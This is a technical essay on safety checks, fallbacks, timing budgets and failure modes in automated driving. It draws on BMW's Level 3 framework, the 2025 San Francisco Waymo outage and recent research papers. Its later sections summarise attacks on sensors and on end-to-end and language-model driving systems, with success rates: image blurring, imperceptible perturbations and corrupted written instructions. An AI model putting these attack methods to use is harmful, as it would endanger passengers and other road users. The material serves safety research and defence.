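*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. BMW's system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

In normal operation, a "comfort channel" drives the car using combined data from all the sensors. Separate radar, camera and LiDAR channels also track surrounding objects. From each of these channels, the system computes a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead at the current speed. If the car violates the constraints from at least two channels, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

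This arrangement avoids the problem of counting paths because the channels vote on whether the car has crossed a limit, a yes-or-no question, rather than on where it should go. The comfort channel can be as complicated as its designers like, because the car's safety doesn't depend on it. Werling and colleagues note that the design closely resembles both doer/checker/fallback and Primary-Guardian-Fallback.

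They use a simplified example to show what the vote achieves. Three sensors each face 1,000 representative encounters with a pedestrian and miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Zero misses in 1,000 encounters doesn't prove that a sensor never fails, so they estimate each failure rate as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. The three estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

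The vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their failures are independent, the probability is:

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

The first three terms add up to (2 + 3 + 6)/1,002², and the last is too small to matter, so *p* is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed pedestrian in roughly 90,000 encounters. BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system as a unit. Testing the sensors separately cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100.

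### Failures with a common cause

The whole saving depends on the sensors failing independently. The beta-factor model, a standard way to relax this assumption, assumes that a fixed share β of a channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels together. If the failure rate is 10⁻³, about that of the best sensor in the example, and 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, all three sensors fail together with probability 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵.

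This term is almost as large as the result of the independent calculation, so the vote fails about twice as often as first calculated. If the share is 10 per cent, the common-cause term is 10⁻⁴ and the vote fails about ten times as often.

Better sensors don't solve this. If every sensor were ten times more reliable, the independent part would fall by a factor of 100, to about 10⁻⁷. The common-cause part would fall only by a factor of 10, to 10⁻⁶, and would then account for about 90% of the failures.

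Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem either. A joint failure with probability 10⁻⁵ per encounter has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 encounters. It would take about 100,000 encounters to expect one, and the vote was supposed to make that much testing unnecessary. Werling and colleagues accept that the parameters of such models are hard to estimate from rare failures.

Another of their examples has a stricter target. When a vehicle has stopped partly across the lane, the system may fail in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. The common-cause term of 10⁻⁵ is 20 times that limit, and the independent term is about as large, so the sensors would have to be better as well as more independent. Werling and colleagues chose their numbers for clarity, so these results don't measure the safety of BMW's actual system.

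The classic evidence against assuming that failures are independent comes from an experiment on ordinary software that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of the same program from the same specification. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. In 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed, and in two of those cases eight versions did. Independent failures would have coincided far less often.

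The students had not copied one another. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. The experiment shows that building programs separately isn't enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. It doesn't show that extra versions are useless, and student programs from the 1980s differ greatly from neural networks. The two inertial units on Ariane 5 had even less protection against shared failures, since they ran the same software.

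Mobileye does treat the chance that its perception system misses a critical object as the product of the chances that the camera subsystem and the combined radar and LiDAR subsystem each miss it. Multiplying is easier to justify for different kinds of sensor than for different programmers, because darkness impairs a camera but doesn't affect a laser. But some conditions are hard for several kinds of sensor at once. Werling and colleagues give the example of stationary objects, which radar and LiDAR software can both fail to separate from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens its stopping distance.

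BMW's framework is meant to reduce such overlaps and then model those that remain. In its example, engineers train the radar, camera and LiDAR networks on separate datasets. They also run track experiments to find conditions that affect several sensors, and add these to a simulation of the whole car.

For simplicity, the example ignores errors in the car's speed reading and its lane estimate, which are both possible common causes of failure. Each channel reads the car's own speed, and an obstacle counts as dangerous only if the lane estimate, which Werling and colleagues base on the camera, the map and satellite positioning, places it in the car's lane. If that estimate were wrong, three healthy sensors could all detect a stopped vehicle and the car might still treat it as being in the next lane.

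The β of 1 per cent in the calculation above might be reasonable for accidental failures, but no fixed value describes an attacker. For someone who has found an object that both the camera and the LiDAR miss, β is close to 100 per cent.

### Can the fallback recover from where the car is?

Even a fallback that works perfectly has to start from the car's current speed and position. At 30 mph, the car from the first section needs 15 metres to stop if it brakes as hard as it can and 26 metres if it brakes gently. If a fallback that only brakes gently takes over at that speed 20 metres from an obstacle, the car will hit the obstacle. To stop in time, the car must already have slowed to about 26 mph when the fallback takes over.

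Vitelli and colleagues ran into this problem in one of their simulations. The neural network's last acceptable path had taken the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback took over, but it could no longer keep a comfortable distance. The earlier paths had all passed the checks, which didn't limit how close the car could get to the edge of its lane.

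*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) proposes a controller that prevents this by planning the fallback before anything goes wrong. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again.

The method starts from a recovery set, a group of states where the vehicle can remain safe without the sensor that may fail. For a delivery drone that avoids obstacles by camera, one recovery set is being parked in a field, where it doesn't need its camera to remain safe. Being parked on a busy road doesn't qualify because a vehicle could hit the drone.

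At every step, the controller computes two plans. The normal plan pursues the mission using camera data. The fallback plan uses only the measurements that should survive a camera failure, and it must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps for any wind within known limits. Both plans begin with the same action, so after taking it the drone can still follow the rest of the fallback plan. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the controller switches to that fallback, which it computed before the fault. It does the same if it can't find a new pair of plans that meets these conditions.

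The researchers compared this with a simulated drone that began to plan its fallback only after its vision failed. Both had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a road. The drone without a prepared fallback lost its vision and crash-landed in the strip. The other slowed down at the edge and crossed only after it had found a fallback that would let it reach the other side. This precaution made its flight slower even when nothing went wrong.

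The same approach worked in a flight simulator, where a plane taxied along a runway using a neural network trained only on images from clear mornings. The fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs in changing weather to set the alarm threshold, then tested the system on 900 more. With the permitted risk set at 10 per cent, the plane never left the runway. Over 80 per cent of the runs stopped by the fallback would otherwise have failed, and the remaining stops were unnecessary.

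The guarantee holds only if the alarm sounds no later than the first serious perception error and the measurements used by the fallback stay accurate. The drone simulations assumed a perfect alarm. The second condition is reasonable if rain has blinded a camera, but an attacker might also falsify the speed sensor. A system that can work out which sensors are false, as DeLorean did on drones, would have to choose a fallback that doesn't rely on them. Sinha and colleagues also don't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm, which suits a plane on a runway better than a taxi in a city.

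### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

An office computer can shut down when it detects a fault, but a car at speed can't. According to Steiner, in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars*, a safe self-driving car has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. How much has to keep working depends on what the car does next:

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
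|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Traffic from behind, blocked roads |
| Pull over | Also perception, localisation and planning until the car reaches the roadside | The car may rely on the data that failed the check |
| Drive on with reduced functions | Enough healthy sensors for a lower speed or a simpler route | A second fault, or a cause that also affects the remaining sensors |

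Stopping in lane needs the least from the system, so it is the natural choice when perception or localisation is in doubt. It carries fairly little risk in a traffic jam, but a stationary car on a fast road is a serious hazard. In the product example that Werling and colleagues use, which resembles BMW's system, the car stops in its lane if the driver doesn't take over in time or if a fault prevents it from continuing safely.

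Whatever caused a fault can also impair the system's response to it, even when the response is simply to stop. Werling and colleagues describe a car that is meant to brake to a halt when its steering control fails. If the steering has failed because the road is slippery, the brakes will be less effective too.

Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but it requires manoeuvring through traffic when the system's data may be wrong. The Cruise crash showed how dangerous that can be. Driving on more slowly is the least disruptive choice when the fault is limited and well understood. Werling and colleagues mention heavy rain, which can lead the system to slow down, ask the driver to take over or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) states that there is no widely accepted architecture that keeps a car safe in complex surroundings while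 keeping it driving as much as possible.

The most detailed rules are in UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping in cars that still have a driver since 2021. The system must first ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. The car then slows down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The original rules had the car stop in its lane, and amendments allowed lane changes and speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour.

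At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers 167 metres in the ten seconds the rule requires, and the system must drive safely for that whole distance after detecting a fault in itself. The rule therefore includes Steiner's requirement that the system keep working after a fault.

National and state laws on driverless cars specify the manoeuvre in less detail. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving defines the minimal-risk condition by its purpose, which is to keep other road users as safe as possible in the current traffic. It also requires a human supervisor who can approve a manoeuvre remotely or switch off the driving system. California's vehicle code requires an autonomous car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and the operator can't take control. Under either law, engineers still have to decide which faults require the car to stop in its lane and which leave it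 able to reach the roadside.

Attackers can also exploit a car's caution. Someone who wants to block a road only has to make a check fail, not control the car or make it crash, because the car will then stop by itself. A false alarm that delays one passenger by a few minutes could be much more serious if an attacker could trigger it in a hundred cars at once.

### When a whole fleet needs help at once

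On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed how this could happen without an attacker. A fire at a substation cut off 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Driverless Waymo taxis stalled in the streets. Some stopped in front of junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

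Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. With lights out across the city, these requests spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

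Asking for help is a sensible fallback for a single car, but the cars share the staff who answer. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 20 requests arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has 200 ahead of it and waits five minutes. A system that copes easily with ordinary demand can therefore fail quickly when demand triples. The numbers in this example are invented, as Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, staff or stalled cars.

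This is a common-cause failure across cars instead of sensors. If cars needed help for unrelated reasons, their requests would be spread over the day and a small team could handle them. The power cut caused many cars to send requests at the same time. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and found that they worked in smaller outages.

According to a commentary by Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as a separate case.

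According to Mission Local (2025), Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending service, and its cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. In the meantime, the company told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. The cars could still drive, so pulling over was a reasonable choice.

The company has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but each car will cross some junctions without the human confirmation it would have sought before. It also gives the whole fleet one more shared input, so a false report of a power cut would reach every car at once.

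A different remedy for the cars that stopped in the middle of junctions doesn't depend on how fast anyone answers. The reasoning of Sinha and colleagues implies that a car should enter a junction only if it already has a way to get out without help. If it needs confirmation, it should ask while still behind the line, where a long wait delays the traffic behind it but leaves the junction clear for an ambulance.

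## How much time can a check take?

A car waiting behind the line at a junction can take its time over a check. A moving car gets closer to the hazard while the check runs, so engineers have to start from the time available. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, calls this the fault-tolerant time interval. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the standard's definition: the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a failure if no safety mechanism acts. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, the system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state before the interval ends:

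detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The limit covers everything that happens after the fault begins. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies it to the switch from the main driving channel to the fallback. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies the same intervals to attacks. In its tests, replacement software ran in a container, an isolated package that holds one program, and took up to 1.71 seconds to start, during which a car at 30 mph would travel 23 metres.

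For a car, the reaction consists of a decision and a physical response. A car 20 metres from a stop line at 30 mph will reach the line in 1.5 seconds if it doesn't slow down. Braking to a halt takes 2.2 seconds, but the car can still stop before the line because it covers less ground once it starts to slow. The time budget is therefore the time left before the brakes must take hold, and detection, decision and the delay in the brakes all have to fit inside it.

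### Five metres to spare

Suppose low sun hides the stop sign from the camera until the car is 20 metres from the line. The budget then depends heavily on speed, assuming the car brakes as hard as it can:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Distance to spare | Time budget | Frames at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 9.6 m | 0.86 s | 8 |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 5.0 m | 0.37 s | 3 |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | None | None | 0 |

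At 30 mph, a rule that waits for three agreeing frames uses most of the 5 metres available. If the sign appears just after the camera has taken a frame, the three frames take 0.3 seconds and the car covers 4.0 metres. That leaves one metre, or about 0.07 seconds, for all the computing and for the brakes to take hold. If the rule waited for a fourth frame, the car would cover 5.4 metres, which is more than the available distance.

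The same rule would have been harmless if the sign had come into view at 45 metres, as in the first section.

### Fewer false alarms, slower detection

Waiting for more frames is a way to avoid false alarms. The theory of quickest detection gives the price. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden showed that, when false alarms are rare, the best achievable average delay is approximately:

delay in samples ≈ ln(*N*) / *I*

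*N* is the average number of samples between false alarms, and *I* is the information each sample gives about whether something has changed. If the noise is normally distributed and a fault shifts the residual by *d* standard deviations, *I* is *d*²/2.

The cumulative-sum test shows where the formula comes from. In the test's ideal form for this problem, each sample adds *d*(*x* − *d*/2) to the sum, where *x* is the residual measured in standard deviations. In normal operation *x* averages zero, so the sum drifts down. After the fault *x* averages *d*, so the sum rises by an average of *d*²/2 per sample. A threshold of ln(*N*) keeps false alarms at least *N* samples apart on average, and after the fault the sum takes about ln(*N*)/(*d*²/2) samples to reach it.

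At ten samples a second, a million samples is about 28 hours:

| Size of the shift | Delay with a false alarm every 1,000 samples | Delay with a false alarm every million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 14 samples, 1.4 s | 28 samples, 2.8 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 3.5 samples, 0.35 s | 7 samples, 0.7 s |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5 samples, 0.15 s | 3 samples, 0.3 s |

With a budget of 0.37 seconds, the test can detect only a shift of about three standard deviations at a false-alarm rate that passengers might tolerate. The figures are rough for delays of a few samples, and they assume that the test is tuned to the actual size of the shift and that the noise is independent from sample to sample. Camera errors tend to persist from frame to frame, so each new frame adds less information and real delays will usually be longer.

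The formula also suggests that a more accurate model of the vehicle, like those in SAVIOR, shortens the delay more than a carefully chosen threshold does, because it reduces the noise. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay in the table. Halving the noise makes the same fault twice as large in standard deviations, which cuts the delay to a quarter.

False-positive rates in published tests are often far too high for a system to act directly on each alarm. The lower of the two rates that Tsai and colleagues' results imply, 3.98 per cent in the QCar's laser test, would produce a false alarm about every 2.5 seconds at ten samples a second.

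If false positives were independent, requiring three in a row would stretch the gap between false alarms to about 27 minutes, and requiring four would stretch it to about 11 hours. In the stop-sign example, though, the fourth sample arrives too late. Requiring consecutive positives also makes misses more likely. A detector that flags 90 per cent of attacked samples has only a 73 per cent chance of flagging the first three. Ganiuly and colleagues' three-frame rule for emergency braking had the same trade-off.

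### How long does driving software take?

A check shares the time available with the rest of the software. *Pylot* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021) compared each module's result with the world at the moment the result arrived, whereas researchers used to score modules on recorded data as if they produced results instantly. In a simulated city, with the car travelling at 20 metres per second, a delay of 35 milliseconds halved the score of an otherwise perfect pedestrian detector. The car moves only 0.7 metres in that time, but the score depends on how well the detected and true boxes overlap in the image, and a pedestrian's box is narrow.

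A delay of 20 milliseconds did not lower the median score at 10 metres per second but reduced it to zero at 40. At high speeds, fast detectors with lower accuracy therefore scored better than slow, accurate ones. A tracker or predictor can make up for some of the delay by estimating where each object is now, but this adds another step that can enlarge an error.

He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed Autoware on a full-size self-driving vehicle. The times run from the sensor data entering the software to a driving decision, and exclude the brakes:

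| Stage | Average | 99th percentile | Average distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 158 ms | 1.2 m |
| Localisation | 31 ms | 91 ms | 0.4 m |
| Perception | 281 ms | 521 ms | 3.8 m |
| Planning | 119 ms | 267 ms | 1.6 m |
| Total | 522 ms | 1,037 ms | 7.0 m |

The average alone exceeds the five metres in the stop-sign example, before any check has run. The total in the 99th-percentile column is the sum of the four stages' separate 99th percentiles, so it describes a moment when every stage is slow at once. If the stages slowed down independently, the 99th percentile for the whole chain would be nearer 0.7 seconds, though a busy scene may well slow several of them together.

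About 369 of the 522 milliseconds were spent passing data between programs through ROS 2, widely used open-source software for connecting the parts of a robot. He and Shi built a faster alternative that keeps sensor data in shared memory and overwrites old frames. They installed it only in localisation, which then produced 9.5 position estimates a second instead of 7.5. They calculate from the delay measured at each connection that using it throughout would cut the average to 290 milliseconds. At 30 mph that would save about three metres of travel, more than the distance covered during two frames of checking.

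The order in which a processor runs its tasks also affects the delay. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) used a benchmark that imitates Autoware's workload and measured the delay from the LiDAR to the module that estimates collisions. Better scheduling brought the worst case below 25 milliseconds, a 63 per cent improvement on the standard scheduler. Both schedulers met the benchmark's deadline of 100 milliseconds. The benchmark doesn't run real perception networks, so its times can't be compared with those from He and Shi's vehicle.

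Large neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path can take longer. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a full-size car that adjusted its controls every 10 milliseconds and needed each new plan within 1.2 seconds. One model, DriveVA, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but the typical time from reading the newest camera frame to finishing the plan was 1.50 seconds, because the system also had to convert images, pass data and wait for the next frame. The image behind the plan in use was typically 2.26 seconds old, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 30 metres.

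Huang and colleagues timed six models on board. Five met the deadline when only computing time was counted, but only three met it at the 95th percentile of the whole delay. Those three completed 14 of 15 trips on a 143-metre route, while two of the models that missed the deadline completed none of their ten. One of those two missed it by just 4 milliseconds, so something other than delay must explain most of its failures.

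A more direct test added delay to a model that completed every trip without it. The model finished all six trips with an extra half-second or second, but neither of the two trips with an extra two seconds. The car drove at no more than 4 metres per second. At 30 mph, a normal town speed, it would cover the same distance in less than a third of the time, so an extra second on that route corresponds to about 0.3 seconds in town.

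### Before the command or alongside it

A check can run before the car acts or while it acts. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes the first, using a simple module with fixed rules to test every proposed manoeuvre before it reaches the controls. Every command must therefore wait for the check, including a command to brake. If the check takes 50 milliseconds, a car at 30 mph travels another 0.67 metres before it starts braking.

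Running the check alongside the command avoids this delay, but lets the car act on bad data until the check raises an alarm. This is acceptable for an action the car can quickly reverse. For example, accelerating by mistake at 3 metres per second squared for 50 milliseconds changes the speed by only 0.15 metres per second. Running the check alongside the command is a poor choice for a commitment such as entering a junction. Checking first has the least downside when the car is already stationary, as in the Cruise crash.

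The car can also respond in steps. In the stop-sign example, it could brake gently after the first frame and brake hard only after the third. It would then stop about 1.5 metres sooner than if it had waited for all three, and a false alarm would cause only a slight, brief slowing. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's system did not brake at all during its one-second delay.

If a check delays a new plan, the controller has to act without it until it arrives. In simulations by Huang and colleagues with a half-second deadline for plans, the car repeated its last steering and speed command until a late plan arrived, and with one model it collided on 80 to 90 per cent of routes. When the camera image froze for up to three seconds but the model kept planning with the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed close to normal. A controller should therefore keep steering along the last accepted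 path using fresh measurements of the car's speed and position. This can't help with a pedestrian who steps out after the image has frozen.

### Which checks to run, and how often

A check that runs before every command also has to keep up with the sensors. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) gives the example of a car that must process a frame every 33 milliseconds with a detector that takes 25.5. That leaves 7.5 milliseconds for a check on the same processor. Running the detector twice to compare its answers would take 51 milliseconds, so frames would pile up or be dropped.

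Engineers can run quick checks on every cycle and slower ones less often. Comparing a measured turning rate with a predicted one takes a few arithmetic operations, so it can run every time. A check that runs at intervals may not start until a full interval after a fault begins, so the interval, the check's running time and the response must together fit within the time available. When the sign is visible from 45 metres, 2.2 seconds are available, and hashing the detector's files once a second could fit. The QCar's longer intervals of three and five seconds could not guarantee a response in time.

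Checking fewer files shortens the wait between checks of each one. Suppose a computer has 40 files to hash and spreads out the work by hashing one every tenth of a second. It returns to each file every four seconds. If only eight of the files affect safety and it skips the rest, it returns to each of the eight every 0.8 seconds with no extra load. Tsai and colleagues recommend this approach, hashing critical files on a staggered schedule.

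To decide which modules needed protection, Gan, Whatmough and colleagues, in *BRAUM*, injected 14,196 errors into Autoware in simulation and traced which ones reached the driving commands. No errors in the camera and LiDAR detectors did, mainly because fusion removed them, but 81 per cent of those in one module near the end of the chain did. The researchers therefore left the detectors unchecked and concentrated on the later modules, where their system recalculated any output that looked abnormal.

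This reduced the figure from 81 per cent to 8 per cent. It increased that module's running time by half, but the module normally took less than 0.6 milliseconds, so the delay was tiny. The researchers loosened the threshold to six standard deviations where a smoothing filter followed, to avoid needless recalculation.

False alarms caused 97 per cent of the remaining failures in the late module, because the system replaced genuine sudden changes with an average of recent values. This is worrying in a car, where an emergency stop is a genuine sudden change. Leaving the detectors unchecked is also reasonable only for errors that fusion can remove, and fusion cannot correct for an object hidden from both the camera and the LiDAR.

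Drones allow much less time per cycle but provide more data. PX4's innermost control loop runs 400 times a second, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds per cycle, and Zhang and colleagues give a rate of 100 to 250 cycles a second for the loops that follow a drone's path. A 5-millisecond check would take up a twentieth of each cycle in a car planner that runs ten times a second, but it would take up two cycles of the drone's inner loop. Any check slower than simple arithmetic has to run outside that loop.

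The drone's higher sampling rate speeds up detection. For a shift of one standard deviation and a false alarm every 28 hours, the formula gives 35 samples at 400 a second, or 0.09 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the car. Vibration makes neighbouring samples from a drone's motion sensors similar, so the actual advantage is smaller. The drone also needs fast detection more than the car does, because it can't stop in the air and wait for a slow check if its stabilisation fails.

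### Deadlines that change with the scene

A single deadline for every scene wastes time on an empty road and may be too long when someone steps out. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) varies the deadline with the car's speed and the paths of other road users. It shows why neither the fastest nor the most accurate detector is always best. One detector recognised a pedestrian from 72 metres away, while a faster one recognised one only within 40 metres. At 17 metres per second, the car needed 43 metres to stop even with the faster detector, so it had to use the slower one to detect the pedestrian from far enough away. At 7 metres per second, it could stop in 7.7 metres with the fast detector and 11.1 with the slow one, so it needed the fast one to stop in time for a pedestrian who stepped out 10 metres ahead.

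The researchers drove a simulated car for 50 kilometres through difficult traffic under four ways of running the software:

| How the modules ran | Collisions |
|---|---|
| At fixed intervals based on worst-case times | 78 |
| As soon as their inputs arrived | 36 |
| With the best fixed deadline | 34 |
| With deadlines that changed with the scene | 25 |

The paper's headline figure of 68 per cent fewer collisions compares the last row with the first. Most of that reduction came from dropping the worst-case intervals. Changing the deadline reduced collisions from 34 to 25. If collisions were independent random events, that difference could easily be due to chance.

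The paper's method for handling late results may be just as useful. If a module misses its deadline, a separate routine immediately sends out a usable result, such as the previous plan adjusted to the car's current position. The slower calculation can continue in the background and improve the next plan. The software missed 0.6 per cent of its overall deadlines without these routines and none with them. A late consistency check could use the same arrangement, provided the software doesn't treat an unfinished check as passed.

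### Attacks on the timing

An attacker can sometimes succeed by delaying data without falsifying it, as in the earlier demonstration with delayed LiDAR data. An attacker without access to the car's computer could cause a delay by giving the software more work to do. *ADPerf* (2025) found that Autoware and Apollo take longer to detect obstacles as the number of detections rises. Autoware's LiDAR detection averaged 128 milliseconds in random simulated traffic and dropped 6.8 per cent of the frames. In 2022, Gog and colleagues saw the same rise in processing time in all three trackers they timed.

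A flood of false objects could therefore slow the car's response to a real one, even if every false object is far from the car's path. Checks can add to the delay. One that compares every pair of objects needs 45 comparisons for ten objects and 4,950 for a hundred. Recalculating suspicious results, as BRAUM does, gives an attacker another way to slow the system. Limiting the number of objects per frame bounds the running time, but the software must then choose which objects to drop, and it could drop a pedestrian. Keeping the objects that the car could reach soonest is safer than keeping those the detector is most sure of.

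The car also needs a way to detect late data. A check that starts only when new data arrives will never run if the data stops. *Maxwait* (2026) solves this for emergency braking with a timer that starts the braking module whether or not the LiDAR and radar data have arrived. The module can then detect a missing input within a fixed time, even if the whole network has failed. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes TILDE, a tool that tracks the age of the data behind each message and detects missed deadlines while the software runs.

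Both work well against overload and broken connections, but neither would be enough against the false timestamps that Aion is designed to catch. A comparison like Aion's also takes computing time that an attacker may already have used up. The timer and a basic fallback therefore need reserved processor time that the perception software can't use.

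## What changes when language models plan and act?

Most of the checks described so far compare the outputs of separate layers, such as a list of obstacles and a planned path. Some newer driving systems have far fewer of these outputs. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model that includes a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text. It accepts written instructions as well as images, and some versions write a short explanation of what the car is about to do.

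These networks pass information between their parts as long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so a check may have no lists of obstacles to compare. It can still examine the input images, the output path and any explanation given with the path.

### How far small disturbances carry

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop simulation. It disturbed the camera images but not the LiDAR or other sensors. Some runs blurred the images to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser. Others imitated electromagnetic interference or added faint patterns that make detectors report nonexistent objects.

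The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. Hitting another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6. Blur had the largest effect:

| Frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser still completed 65 per cent of the route, but its penalty equalled that for about twelve collisions with other vehicles, even though its LiDAR was working. When only one frame in 11 was blurred, about two a second, the penalty still equalled that for two such collisions, although a conventional tracker can usually handle a single bad frame.

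The exact scores deserve little weight because they all come from a single 1.1-kilometre route. Transfuser scored 13 with mild interference in every fourth frame and 100 with severe interference at the same rate. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack, because in the undisturbed run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to a safety controller that limits the network's commands. That explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

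In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language-action model called SimLingo on ten simulated routes. They altered one frame in ten so slightly that a person would struggle to notice. Average route completion fell from 100 to 17 per cent, with 1.5 collisions per route. Low route completion doesn't always mean dangerous driving, though. Under another attack in the same comparison, it fell to zero because the car never set off.

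This attacker needed access to the inner workings of the model's vision network. The attack also could not respond to a moving car's camera in real time, because each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to compute, and a car at 30 mph would travel 90 metres in that time.

The alterations were much less effective against a model they had not been computed for. On recorded scenes, those made for SimLingo succeeded against Transfuser in only 13 per cent of cases. Those made for Transfuser succeeded against SimLingo in 47 per cent, but five other methods, some of them crude, scored between 45 and 51 per cent on the same test, so SimLingo may react badly to almost any change in its images. The results are weak evidence about whether one attack could affect many makes of car, but every car in a fleet running identical copies of one network would have the same weaknesses.

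### What is left to compare

Sahu and colleagues built a detector that uses only the images. It compares the overlapping views from three cameras with one another, and each set of views with the previous set. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the detector is reliable. It raised no false alarms on the 1,780 undisturbed samples, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 600 would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing equally well. At 20 samples a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every 30 seconds on average. The researchers had also trained the detector on examples of the same three attacks. When they tried a method that treats attacks as unusual images, it could partly separate the blurred images but not the other two kinds. They leave the response to an alarm, such as switching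 to a backup controller, to future work.

Comparing the planned path with a separate perception channel doesn't require examples of attacks. Suppose an end-to-end model plans to stay in its lane at 30 mph for the next three seconds, travelling 40 metres. If a simple LiDAR detector finds a solid object in the lane 25 metres ahead, the path fails the check, whatever went wrong inside the network. This is the checker and fallback design described earlier, with the end-to-end model as the complex planner.

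The drawback is that developers must keep some of the conventional perception software that the end-to-end model was supposed to replace. The separate channel also needs its own sensors, since a checker that used the same blurred images could miss the same object. Some bad plans would still pass, because LiDAR can detect a wall but not the colour of a traffic light.

The model's explanation can also be compared with its planned path. If the text reads "slow down for the stopped vehicle" and the path speeds up, something is wrong. But words describe motion only loosely, so a dangerous path can still match the text. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph with a stopped vehicle 30 metres ahead. Braking at 4 metres per second squared and braking at 2 both count as slowing down, but the first stops the car in 22 metres, while the second needs 45 metres and ends in a collision.

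### Does the stated reasoning match the motion?

A driving model's explanation is useful for checking its driving only if the explanation changes when the driving does. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested this on Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two driving models from the chip maker Nvidia that write out their reasoning and produce a path. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards.

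The researchers left the images unchanged and corrupted only the written instruction, using scrambled words, odd capitals and wrong characters but keeping the intended meaning. A speech-recognition system might introduce similar errors.

In closed-loop simulations of 50 driving clips, with a new random corruption at every step, attacks on the model's path succeeded in 72 per cent of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks on the stated reasoning succeeded in 48 to 62 per cent of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the reasoning the researchers examined.

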